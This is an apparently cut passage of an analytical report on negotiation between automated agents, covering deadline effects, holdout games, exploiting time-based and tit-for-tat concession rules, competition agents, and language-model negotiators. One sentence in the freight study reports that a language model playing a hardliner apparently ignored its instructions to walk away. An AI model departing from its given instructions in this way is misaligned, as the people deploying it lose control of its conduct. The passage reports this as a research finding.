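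In a log of offers, brinkmanship can look the same as simple delay or a true final offer. An agent that delays, for example to wait out a Boulware rule, expects the other side to concede with time and plans to settle before the talks collapse. An agent with a true final offer prefers no deal to a worse one, so it loses nothing if the talks collapse. A brinkman would lose from a collapse but risks it. Suppose the buyer has a limit of $100 and repeats an offer of $64 in round 10 while the seller asks $96. The buyer would rather pay $96 than leave, but it bets that the seller will give way.

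### Who makes the last offer

The side that makes the last offer the other can still answer is in a strong position. In the running example, suppose that in each round the buyer moves and then the seller. The seller's move in round 10 ends the talks, so a counter-offer there would come too late. Backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first, then gives the result:

1. In round 10, the seller can take the buyer's offer or get nothing. It gains from any price above its $60 cost.
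2. Knowing this, the buyer offers $61 in round 10 and keeps $39.
3. In round 9, the buyer refuses any ask above $61, because it can buy at that price one move later.
4. The same holds in every earlier round, so the buyer can offer $61 in round 1, and the seller has nothing to gain by refusing.

The seller moves last but can only accept or reject the buyer's final offer, so the buyer gets nearly everything. If the seller could make one more counter-offer and the buyer could reply to it, the seller would ask $99 instead. This difference in the rules is worth $38 to whichever side it favours.

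Delay also has to waste little of the surplus. The buyer could claim only about 60 per cent of the surplus in round 1 if 10 per cent of it disappeared with every move, but 99 per cent if the loss were 0.1 per cent, which is closer to the case of two programs that answer in seconds.

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. In theory the proposer gets nearly everything, but in laboratories the other person gets close to half. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) designed a game in which a deadline should matter more. A proposer offers part of 25 tokens, and after each refusal must either raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, the responder should in theory get 24 tokens, since the proposer would always rather add one more than quit. With a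 deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second to make its offer, and should in theory get the 24 tokens instead.

The last two columns of the table count a failed game as zero for both players.

| Deadline | Responder's tokens in a deal | Games without a deal | Proposer's average over all games | Responder's average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 13% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
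| 3 minutes | 11.5 | 20% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 minute | 10.5 | 22% | 11.3 | 8.2 |

The split moved in the direction theory predicts, but only by a few tokens. Under the one-minute deadline, 87.5 per cent of deals came in the last ten seconds. Proposers earned about one token more per game than they did with no deadline, even counting the games that failed. Responders earned over three tokens less, so the combined payoff fell.

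Both sides also need to know which round is last. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a responder that cannot tell how close the deadline is. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps repeating its own preferred terms until the final period and only then considers offering the responder's preferred terms. A responder that thinks time remains may sensibly refuse an ultimatum, so its confusion gives it bargaining power. In the running example, a buyer that offers $61 in round 10 to a seller that believes it is round 7 will probably lose its $39.

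### The holdout game

Sometimes neither side has a clear last offer, for instance when both can send offers at any moment until a clock runs out. Each must then decide whether to settle or hold out without seeing the other's decision. Suppose they trade at $80 if both settle, and a side that holds out alone gets a price $16 better. The buyer's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Seller settles | Seller holds out |
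|---|---|---|
| Buyer settles | $20, $20 | $4, $36 |
| Buyer holds out | $36, $4 | $0, $0 |

If the buyer is certain to hold out, the seller does best to settle for $4, and the same is true the other way round. These are two equilibria of the game. In the third, each side decides at random. Let p be the chance that the other side holds out. The two choices then bring, on average:

settle: 4p + 20(1 − p)

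hold out: 36(1 − p)

Holding out and settling have equal expected payoffs when the other side holds out with probability p = 0.8. If both sides hold out with that probability, 64 per cent of negotiations fail and each side's expected payoff is $7.20, although each would get $20 if both settled. A promise to settle wouldn't help, because the other side could get $36 by holding out against someone who keeps that promise.

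The failure rate depends on how greedy the holdout is. If a lone holdout gets w dollars of the $40 and the other side gets the rest, then

p = (w − 20)/20

When a lone holdout gets $30, each side holds out half the time and 25 per cent of negotiations fail. When a lone holdout gets $22, each side holds out one time in ten and 1 per cent fail. Demanding $36 leaves the other side so little that it loses almost nothing by refusing.

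The game shows that most worthwhile deals can fail without either side making a mistake. The percentages are not forecasts, because real agents usually see some of each other's moves and do not know that the surplus is exactly $40.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A buyer's threat to walk away from a profitable deal is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in nuclear strategy, where carrying out a threat would destroy the side that made it. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) includes a chapter titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A country that cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still threaten to make one more likely. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes him describing this as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that the country making the threat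 does not completely control.

The buyer can do the same on a smaller scale by letting the talks run so late that an accident might end them. Suppose the seller asks $96, for a profit of $36, and expects the buyer to give way eventually if the talks continue. The seller must choose between accepting the buyer's offer now and holding out at the risk that the talks collapse.

| Buyer's offer | Seller's profit if it gives way | Risk at which the seller should give way |
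|---|---|---|
| $64 | $4 | above 89% |
| $75 | $15 | above 58% |
| $85 | $25 | above 31% |

A buyer that offers $64 has to make collapse almost certain before the seller should give in, and it bears that risk too, while a buyer that offers $85 needs a much lower risk of collapse. Reckless waiting therefore works badly with a harsh offer, though an agent that has underestimated the seller's cost may not detect that its offer is harsh.

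### Private and revealed deadlines

An agent's own deadline may be earlier than the one in the protocol. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analysed automated agents that each have a firm deadline the other doesn't know and can make or accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything.

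Suppose the buyer has to stop after round 6 and the seller after round 10. If the buyer proposes $80 in round 3, the seller can infer that the buyer is short of time, because an agent with time to spare would have waited. So the seller refuses and waits for a higher price. If the seller accepts, the buyer learns that the seller was also short of time and that it could have paid less. So neither side proposes a split, and in round 6 the buyer agrees to pay about $100. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases an agent's impatience or dislike of risk does not change this result.

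Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues against hiding a final deadline, although negotiators are often advised to do so and the buyer seems to have good reason to. A final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so a counterpart that knows about it also feels the pressure, according to *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade.

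A seller that starts at $110 and follows a time-based concession rule with β = 0.5, reaching its $60 cost in round 10, is still asking $92 in round 6. A buyer that must finish by round 6 and has kept this deadline secret has to pay $92 or leave. If the seller knows the deadline and adjusts its rule, its price will be down to $60 by then.

This fits Sandholm and Vulkan's theory better than it first appears to. Their buyer has to concede everything because the seller doesn't know that round 6 is the end and so expects to gain by waiting. If the buyer could prove its deadline, the seller would also risk losing the deal, and the two would be in something like the holdout game. The buyer would still be in a difficult position, but a better one than paying $100. However, a deadline is hard to prove, since a buyer with plenty of time could also claim that round 6 was its last. A false deadline is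 manipulative by the disclosure test, because the seller would stop hurrying if it learned that the deadline was false.

The experimental evidence for revealing deadlines also has a weakness. In a 2008 follow-up, Moore and Francesca Gino argued that disclosing a deadline can make even a weak negotiator stronger. Moore has stated on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who handled the data in papers Gino co-wrote, that Gino collected and analysed the data for that study. Other researchers have challenged the data in several of her papers, so the 2008 result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

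### Why deals cluster at the deadline

In laboratory bargaining, agreements cluster near the deadline. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented this deadline effect in 1988. According to Gneezy and colleagues, changes to the set-up affect it much less than they affect other features of the outcome. They also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

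The wish to make the last offer is one explanation, and the experiment with the 25 tokens supports it. Yildiz (2004) proposes another in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, that both sides are too optimistic about their bargaining power. Suppose a coin toss will decide who makes the final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects to get about $28 of the $40 by waiting. No price today can give both sides $28, so they wait.

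Yildiz shows that this effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers very often, because there is then no single final moment to be optimistic about. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, finds a deadline effect even when the deadline is uncertain. In his model, flexible agents copy the demands of obstinate ones, and the uncertainty lets them engage in brinkmanship. A platform that randomised its deadline would therefore remove one cause of last-minute deals but might leave the other in place.

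The deadline also changes who benefits from a reputation for stubbornness. In the Abreu–Gul model, which has no deadline, the more patient party gets more when stubborn types are very rare. Fanning finds that with deadlines of this kind, and stubborn types that each keep to a fixed demand, patience no longer matters and the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution. For two risk-neutral agents with no alternative deal, that solution is an even split, or $80 in the running example.

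Time pressure doesn't always favour the side that applies it. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier experiments, found that people under high time pressure conceded more and were more likely to agree, especially close to the deadline and in simple negotiations. The effect was weaker when the opponent was inflexible and tough, as an agent using brinkmanship is.

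### Ultimatums

*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) splits an ultimatum into a threat to concede nothing more and a threat to leave unless the other side accepts. A counterpart believes both because some negotiators are bound to carry them out, and this lets others bluff by imitating them. The A2A format from 2026 has no message for either threat, so an agent can only hint at them by repeating its offer.

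Ekmekci and Zhang, whose model lets a party take a dispute to a court or arbitrator, also work out when a party without evidence should bluff. That party issues ultimatums at a rising rate at first, but stops once it believes strongly enough that the other side is committed, because the other side would then probably pay to go to court and win. If both sides can issue ultimatums very often, there are equilibria in which neither builds a reputation and the negotiation never ends, so making ultimatums easier can lengthen disputes.

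### What changes for software

A buyer program with no price above $64 in its code is a commitment type, and unlike a person, it cannot raise its limit later. In the holdout game, a seller that knows about this code does best to accept its $4. The buyer's owner therefore gains by committing first and making sure the seller finds out. If both owners write such code without knowing about the other's, every negotiation fails.

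In a structured protocol, however, the buyer cannot show its code, so in a single anonymous negotiation the commitment is just as risky but much less persuasive. It is more useful to an agent that negotiates many times under the same name, because counterparts can learn that the agent never gives way.

When the deadline is a set time, a fast program can send its offer so late that the other side has time to accept it but not to make a counter-offer. The program can therefore be the last proposer whenever it likes. This tactic can backfire against a language model that reasons at length, because the model may not have time to accept. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message. At 50 tokens a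 second, that would take 50 seconds, so the model could not accept an ultimatum that arrived with 30 seconds left. If the deadline is a number of turns, as in the A2A format, speed gives no advantage, and the order of moves decides who makes the last offer.

Messages can also arrive late. Suppose a buyer who values the deal at $100 holds at $70 while the seller asks $90, and the buyer is programmed to accept $90 one second before the deadline if the seller hasn't given way. Let h be the chance that the seller gives way first. The buyer's expected gain is 30h + 10(1 − h) dollars, so the plan beats an even split at $80 if h is above one half. If one last-second message in five arrives too late, that threshold rises only to about 0.55, so the delays hardly discourage the buyer. But with h at 0.6, 8 per cent of negotiations end in an impasse that neither side wanted, because the bluffing buyer's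 acceptance arrives too late.

If both programs are set to accept the other's offer in the last second, their acceptances can cross, so that the buyer has agreed to $90 and the seller to $70. The protocol then needs a rule to decide which deal counts, and a program designed around that rule can exploit it.

### Language models and the clock

Sehgal and colleagues tested how language models handle real-time deadlines. Pairs of agents running the same model negotiated a job contract covering terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date, under limits of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. In one condition the agents were told the limit only at the start, and in the other they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

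| Model | Deals when told the limit once | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |

When the limit was five to nine turns rather than a number of seconds, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 98 to 100 per cent of its deals, so it could negotiate under a limit it could count. The countdown barely changed its offers, but the share of offers that agents accepted rose from 0.6 to 4.5 per cent. GPT-5 reasoned for so long that its negotiations averaged only about 2.5 messages, leaving little room to bargain with or without a countdown.

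Nothing suggests that these failures were brinkmanship, with agents holding out to frighten each other, but a counterpart that saw only the offers would find it hard to tell the difference. Schelling's kind of threat works only if the other side recognises the risk, and a model that doesn't keep track of the time may not. A buyer that waits for such a seller to give way will often lose the deal. Like the responder that cannot tell how late it is, the seller would have some protection against ultimatums, but it would lose sales for the same reason.

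However, the models were easy to hurry. When the experimenters briefly reminded GPT-5.1-chat-latest at every turn to act with urgency, without saying how much time was left, it made more deals than it did with the countdown. A counterpart that can send free text could write a similar message to rush a model into accepting, but a structured protocol has no field for one.

Telling the models to estimate the time themselves had mixed results. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 35.7 per cent of deals with this instruction, compared with 23.7 per cent with a countdown in the same batch of runs. GPT-4.1 improved less than it did with a countdown, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help.

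All these models date from 2025, and the agents could exchange text as well as offers. The experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a program that deliberately waits until the last second, because nobody in it was trying to exploit the deadline. The amount of time available also matters. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 1 per cent of 30-second negotiations without a countdown and 84 per cent with one. With two minutes or more, it closed nearly every deal with or without a countdown.

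## Exploiting agents that follow a fixed concession rule

Brinkmanship is risky because the other side may hold out too. Most of that risk disappears against a buyer program that raises its offers as time passes, since the seller can wait for it to concede. Extreme anchors and false limits have no effect on time-based rules like this, which ignore the counterpart's offers. Tit-for-tat rules concede nothing to a counterpart that merely waits, but they repay any concession, including one in which the counterpart gives up nothing it values.

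### Waiting out a time-based rule

The buyer with β = 0.2 and a limit of $100 offers $66.40 in round 8, $79.50 in round 9 and $100 in round 10. A seller with a cost of $60 makes $19.50 if it accepts in round 9 and $40 if it waits one more round. Let q be the risk that the talks break down in between, for instance because the buyer finds another seller. Waiting pays if

40·(1 − q) > 19.50

which holds for any q below about 51 per cent. Few sellers face a risk that large in a single round. The same calculation for other time-based buyers gives much lower thresholds.

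| β | Offer in round 9 | Seller's profit in round 9 | Risk above which the seller should accept in round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Boulware) | $79.50 | $19.50 | 51% |
| 1 (linear) | $95 | $35 | 13% |
| 2 (conceder) | $97.40 | $37.40 | 6% |

A Boulware rule gives an informed seller the strongest reason to wait, though an owner might choose it because it looks tough. Suppose the talks have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each round. The seller does best to accept $88.70 from the conceder in round 6, because the extra $3.10 on offer in round 7 isn't worth the risk. With the Boulware or the linear buyer, it does best to wait for the full $100, so the conceder gets the best price despite having the softest rule.

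This reverses the usual advice only for a seller that knows the rule, perhaps because it has worked out β from earlier offers. A seller that doesn't know the rule may infer from the buyer's small early concessions that the buyer's limit is near $50, and then leave or lower its own price. Boulware rules do well against such counterparts.

### Faking concessions to a tit-for-tat rule

Suppose a buyer that follows the relative tit-for-tat rule has offered $50, and the seller opens at an unrealistic $200, then asks $100. Because the seller has halved its price, the buyer doubles its offer to $100, giving up the whole $40 surplus in return for a cut that cost the seller nothing.

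A single large drop would look odd to anyone reading the log, but the seller can spread it out. Asks of $200, $160, $128 and $102.40 each cut the price by a fifth, and the buyer answers with $50, $62.50, $78.10 and $97.70. This looks like an ordinary negotiation in which both sides move at the same pace. The opening alone determines the price, as it does with the buyer that meets a seller at the midpoint.

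The table shows what two simple tactics bring the seller against each kind of buyer.

| Buyer's rule | Seller asks $100 throughout | Seller opens at $200, then asks $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based, β = 0.2 | $100, in round 10 | $100, in round 10 |
| Relative tit-for-tat | no deal | $100, as soon as the seller drops its price |

The absurd opening doesn't affect the time-based buyer, but it determines whether the imitator pays $50 more than its first offer or nothing at all.

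An imitator can also profit from a weakness in the other agent's rule without planning to. Suppose the seller follows a Boulware curve with β = 0.2 from $110 down to $60. For eight rounds the seller barely moves, so the tit-for-tat buyer barely moves either. In round 9 the seller asks $80.50, the buyer replies with $68.30, and the seller accepts because its own next ask would be $60. The buyer gets $31.70 of the $40 surplus by copying a seller whose rule forces it to concede heavily at the end.

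### Concessions on issues that cost nothing

An exploiter has more ways to fake concessions when a negotiation covers several issues. Suppose the two agents also negotiate the delivery date. The seller has the item in stock and can deliver tomorrow or in ten days at the same cost, while the buyer's owner values each day saved at $2. The seller first asks $110 with delivery in ten days, then offers delivery tomorrow at the same price. If the buyer's agent scores each offer as a whole, it counts the faster delivery as an $18 concession and raises its own price from $50 to $68.

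The buyer has paid the full $18 that fast delivery is worth to it, though the seller would have given it away. This is manipulation by the disclosure test, because a buyer that knew the seller always holds back fast delivery would refuse to pay for it. The seller can go further and invent a demand, such as a 50 per cent deposit it doesn't want, in order to drop it later.

The tactics that Faratin and colleagues defined set one issue at a time, which blocks this trick. An agent that copies concessions issue by issue responds to an offer of faster delivery by conceding on delivery, not on price. But it also misses honest trades, in which one side concedes on delivery and the other on price.

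Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, describe an agent called Nice Tit for Tat that scores whole offers. An agent can define a concession as a move that benefits itself or as one that hurts the opponent, and it can repay the concession by benefiting the opponent or by giving up something of its own. The designers measure both the concession and the repayment by the agent's own preferences, because every alternative depends on an estimate of the opponent's preferences, which they consider inherently unreliable.

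Measuring concessions this way keeps a seller from benefiting from a padded opening ask. If the buyer's limit is $100 and any ask at or above it scores zero, a drop from $200 to $100 doesn't count as a concession. The scale still counts fast delivery as a concession, because the buyer gains from it whatever it costs the seller.

The agent does keep a model of its opponent, but uses it to choose the offer the opponent will like best among those equally good for itself, and to estimate the Nash point, the deal at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. An agent that matched every gain with an equal sacrifice would settle for half of its maximum score, and many of the scenarios this agent was designed for allow both sides much more. The agent therefore matches the share of the distance to the Nash point that its opponent has covered. If the buyer puts the Nash point at $80 and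 the seller has come down from $100 to $86, the seller has covered 70 per cent of the distance. A buyer that opened at $50 then covers 70 per cent of its own distance and offers $71.

A seller can also exploit the buyer's estimate. If a false curve leads the buyer to estimate the seller's limit at $95, the estimated Nash point moves to $97.50, and the buyer moves toward that price while calculating that it is matching the seller step for step. When an opponent makes a worse offer than before, an ordinary tit-for-tat rule would do the same, but this agent treats the offer as a mistake and waits. A seller can therefore withdraw a concession and keep what the buyer gave in return.

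### How competition agents respond to pressure

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, agents bargain over several issues without knowing each other's preferences or strategies. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyses the 2011 contest. Eighteen teams entered and eight reached the final. Each pair of agents had three minutes to agree, a failed negotiation scored zero, and the agent with the highest average score won. Agents could not carry information from one negotiation to the next, so each had to infer its opponent's preferences and strategy from the offers it received.

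In *What to Bid and When to Stop*, Baarslag (2014) tested how far the agents from 2010 and 2011 would concede. He ran each against a program that repeats its favourite offer until the deadline and against one that concedes linearly over time. An agent's concession rate is 0 if it never moves from its own best deal and 1 if it goes all the way to its opponent's best deal. The buyer in the running example would score 0.59 if it went as far as $79.50. Baarslag sorted the agents into four classes by their rates against the two programs, using boundaries he admits are arbitrary.

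| Class | Example from the 2010 tests | Rate against the conceding program | Rate against the unmoving program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | Boulware rule, β = 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Conceder | linear time-based rule | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Competitor | Agent K, the 2010 winner | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Matcher | simple tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Every time-based rule in the tests had a concession rate of 1.00 against the unmoving program, which only had to wait for the rule to concede. The simple tit-for-tat agent was the only one that matched its opponent's concessions. It gave the unmoving program almost nothing, but it gave the conceding program three times as much as Agent K did. The four best agents of 2010 all had concession rates of 0.20 or less against the conceding program.

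Among the 2011 agents and the standard rules, the concession rate accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores against the conceding program. The agents that conceded least scored highest, as expected against a program that was going to give way in any case. Against the unmoving program, the agents that conceded more tended to do better, since refusing to move earned nothing, but the concession rate accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation.

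In these tests, the Nice Tit for Tat agent behaved more like a Boulware rule than a matcher, giving the conceding program only 0.17 and the unmoving one 0.88. This is probably because it makes larger concessions when time is running out. Its designers added that feature to avoid impasses, but it also gave the agent the weakness of a time-based rule. Baarslag and colleagues describe their agent as tough on hard-headed opponents and too kind to conceding ones, but that description fits the simple version better.

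HardHeaded, the winner in 2011, gave the conceding program 0.04, less than any other finalist. It concedes on a schedule its designers fixed in advance. Baarslag calls it relatively simple and inflexible, and attributes its success to adaptive opponents that eventually accepted its demands. HardHeaded does estimate what its opponent wants, by counting how often each value appears in the opponent's offers. A seller could distort this kind of estimate by repeating a demand it doesn't care about.

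### Gahboninho's test

The 2011 finalist Gahboninho, which three students at Bar-Ilan University entered, looks for opponents that it can press. According to Ben Adar, Sofy and Elimelech, in *Gahboninho*, it puts pressure on strong opponents and adjusts its own stubbornness to their behaviour. Baarslag and colleagues describe how it does this:

1. In its first few offers, the agent concedes steadily until it asks for 90 per cent of its maximum score. This shows whether the opponent is adapting to its concessions.
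2. Meanwhile it estimates the opponent's willingness to concede from how much the opponent's offers vary.
3. If the opponent seems to be conceding or adapting, the agent gives up almost nothing more.
4. If the opponent is even more stubborn, the agent gives way to avoid a breakdown.
5. When time has almost run out, it proposes the best offer that the opponent has made so far.

Because of the fourth step, Gahboninho's concession rate was 0.22 against the conceding program but 0.91 against the unmoving one. An opponent that pretends to be immovable can therefore exploit Gahboninho, although Baarslag found it very robust in the contest as a whole.

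In the running example, a seller with this strategy would quickly detect a linear buyer, which offers $55, $60 and $65 in the first three rounds, and would stop conceding. It would probably misjudge the buyer with β = 0.2, which looks stubborn because it hardly moves for five rounds. The seller would then lower its price for an opponent that was about to pay $100. The test works better when two programs can exchange many offers in three minutes than when they have ten rounds.

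Baarslag sees a dilemma behind these results. An agent can act as a teacher, staying tough until the opponent adapts, or as a learner, making the best of whatever the opponent does. Teachers do well against learners, but two teachers reach no deal. HardHeaded's victory therefore depended on the other entrants. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues also found that some strategies scored well only by exploiting weak opponents and did poorly against the top agents or copies of themselves.

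Tournament scoring gives agents a reason to be tough that real buyers don't have, since a buyer gains nothing from its supplier's failure. Giving a stubborn opponent a good deal raises a rival's average score, so an agent may improve its ranking by refusing, even if it earns nothing from that negotiation.

### MiCRO and the value of opponent modelling

MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) is a simple agent but a strong competitor. Dave de Jonge introduced it in 2022, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) explains how it works. The agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. If it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, it proposes the next deal on the list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers at random. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make,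 and it never goes below its limit.

If the seller keeps repeating one price, a buyer using MiCRO makes two different offers and then stops conceding, so the seller gains nothing more by waiting. MiCRO has no model of its opponent and no parameters to tune.

MiCRO still outperformed top agents from several earlier competitions in de Jonge's tests. It came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that MiCRO formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium, in which no participant would gain by switching to another submitted program. This is compatible with its middling rank that year, because an average score also rewards agents for beating weak opponents by a wide margin.

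De Jonge concluded that the standard competition scenarios may be too simple to show what elaborate opponent models can do, and that designers who use those scenarios should at least compare their agents with MiCRO. Baarslag's tests of opponent models also suggest this. The Bayesian models did worse than no model, while simple models that count values in the opponent's offers came close to the results of an agent with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences, so a better model could add little.

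These findings concern the opponent's priorities across several issues. They are weak evidence against estimating its limit when only a price is at stake.

MiCRO also has a weakness in short price negotiations because it counts new offers regardless of how good they are. Suppose prices move in steps of $5 and the buyer runs MiCRO, starting at $50. A seller that asks $200, $195, $190 and so on makes a new offer every round, but never one the buyer could accept. The buyer still responds with a new offer each time, and its tenth is $95. With $1 steps, its tenth would be only $59, which is below the seller's cost, so even an honest seller would struggle to close a deal. MiCRO was made for long negotiations over many possible deals, and its designers present it as a benchmark that isn't meant for practical use.

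With more than two parties, an agent that imitates concessions must also choose which opponent to copy. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered a version of MiCRO that matches whichever opponent has made the most new offers. If two agents use this version and a third refuses to concede, the two keep conceding in response to each other and may end with a deal that is excellent for the third and poor for both of them. Matching the average has a similar flaw. They therefore had MiCRO follow the opponent that has made the fewest new offers, and this version outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions.

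### The freight study

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) uses a simulation to compare the two families of rules on a single price. A freight broker buys transport from carriers (trucking companies) and has ten rounds to agree on a rate for each load. It has a price band for the load, for example $1,800 to $2,400, with a target in the middle, and it never offers more than the top of the band. Under the time-based rules, its offers start at the bottom of the band and rise towards the target. In every negotiation, the simulation moves the target up or down by 5 to 40 per cent at some point between rounds 2 and 7 to imitate a change in the market.

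Five broker rules each met five scripted carriers on 350 synthetic loads at each of 12 band widths, which makes 105,000 negotiations. The broker rules were:

- A Boulware rule with β = 0.6, much milder than the buyer with β = 0.2. In the running example it would offer about $65.70 in round 5 instead of $51.60.
- A linear rule.
- A Conceder rule with β = 2.
- Generous tit-for-tat, which copies the carrier's concessions in dollars. If the carrier's latest concession is less than 5 per cent of the room the broker has left, the broker gives up 15 per cent of that room anyway, with a probability of 30 per cent.
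- Nguyen and colleagues' own rule, which sets β from the width of the band. It concedes early when there is little money at stake and late when there is a lot.

Two of the five carriers are hard to deal with. The anchoring carrier opens at 95 per cent of the band, makes one large drop, then concedes 2 per cent a round, and leaves after round 9 if the broker is still below the middle of the band. The hardliner barely moves and leaves in round 8 if the broker hasn't covered 60 per cent of the band. The other three are a cooperative carrier, a tit-for-tat carrier and one that concedes quickly after round 7.

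Savings in the table are the share of the band that the broker keeps when it reaches a deal, so 1 means it paid the minimum. The last column multiplies savings by the overall agreement rate, so a lost load counts as zero.

| Broker's rule | Deals with anchoring carriers | Deals with hardliners | Deals overall | Savings per deal | Savings over all loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 29.9% | 0% | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.48 |
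| Conceder | 50.8% | 10.8% | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.46 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 6.5% | 26.1% | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.46 |
| β from band width | 25.2% | 4.6% | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.45 |

The two families fail against different carriers, as the theory suggests. Tit-for-tat did worst against the anchoring carrier because it copied the carrier's tiny steps and ran out of rounds. It did best against the hardliner because its random concessions sometimes broke the deadlock. The study didn't measure what the broker loses through these concessions. Over nine rounds, a carrier that never moved would receive on average about a third of the broker's room to concede, so a carrier can partly exploit the generous version by waiting.

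The gap between Boulware and Conceder against anchoring carriers probably reflects the simulated price changes and the carrier's exit rule more than any general resistance to anchoring. By round 9 the Boulware broker has moved 84 per cent of the way to its target and the Conceder 95 per cent. If the target is in the middle of the band, both offers are still below the middle, so the carrier leaves unless the target is revised upward by enough. If half the revisions are upward and their sizes are spread evenly, Boulware gets a large enough one on about 30 per cent of loads and Conceder on about 49 per cent. These figures almost exactly match the agreement rates in the table.

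The rules also differ less when lost loads count as zero, with all of them saving between 45 and 48 per cent of the band. A broker that loses a customer along with the load would put more weight on agreement and prefer the Conceder.

Revising the target creates a further problem for the fixed time-based rules. If the target falls, the formula may produce a lower offer than the last one, which a carrier would take as bad faith. This happened 0.26 times per negotiation with the Conceder and 0.07 times with Boulware. The rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose never withdrew an offer, because it finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there, holding its offer if that already exceeds the new target. Its formula, 3 divided by the gap between floor and target in per cent, is also simple enough for a carrier to copy. A carrier that knew the formula and could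 roughly estimate the gap would know how long to wait.

None of the scripted carriers played a best response to the broker it faced. A carrier that knew it faced a time-based rule would stay until round 10 and accept the broker's last offer if that covered its cost. The hardliner leaves in round 8 with nothing, and the carrier that concedes after round 7 does so just before a Boulware broker raises its offers most. The study therefore shows how the rules fare against five bargaining styles. It doesn't measure their exploitability, which is how much more a counterpart can gain by playing the best response to a rule than by bargaining in an ordinary way.

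Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the broker with a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, that chose its own prices. It reached deals in 69.6 per cent of negotiations, against 64.4 per cent for their formula on comparable loads, a difference that could be due to chance. The model closed deals more often with anchoring carriers (60.9 per cent against 24.4) and hardliners (32.9 against 4.4), but saved less per deal (0.642 against 0.690). It also withdrew an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation, which its instructions did not forbid.

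In a final experiment, the same model was told to imitate the five styles and played the carriers in 6,750 negotiations against the formula that sets β from the band width.

| Carrier's style | Deals, scripted | Deals, language model | Savings per deal, scripted | Savings per deal, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100% | 99.7% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Tit-for-tat | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
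| Concedes late | 100% | 71.6% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Anchoring | 24.4% | 63.0% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Overall agreement rose from 64.4 to 75.8 per cent, and savings stayed about the same. The model played the hardliner less strictly than the script did, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it sometimes ignored its instructions to walk away. The scripted percentages come from only 45 negotiations per style, so the 4.4 per cent figure represents two deals. The language-model carriers never faced the Boulware, Conceder or tit-for-tat brokers, so the study did not test whether a model would find and exploit the weakness of a fixed rule.

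## How language-model negotiators behave when only offers are exchanged

A language model has no concession formula for a counterpart to work out, but it may still be predictable. If it tends to open, concede and settle in the same way, a counterpart can learn much of what a formula would reveal. A seller agent with a cost of $60 that regularly settles at $62 against a copy of itself bargains badly, but showing that it is exploitable requires an experiment in which a buyer that knows about this habit pays less than an ordinary buyer would.

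### A house sale in numbers

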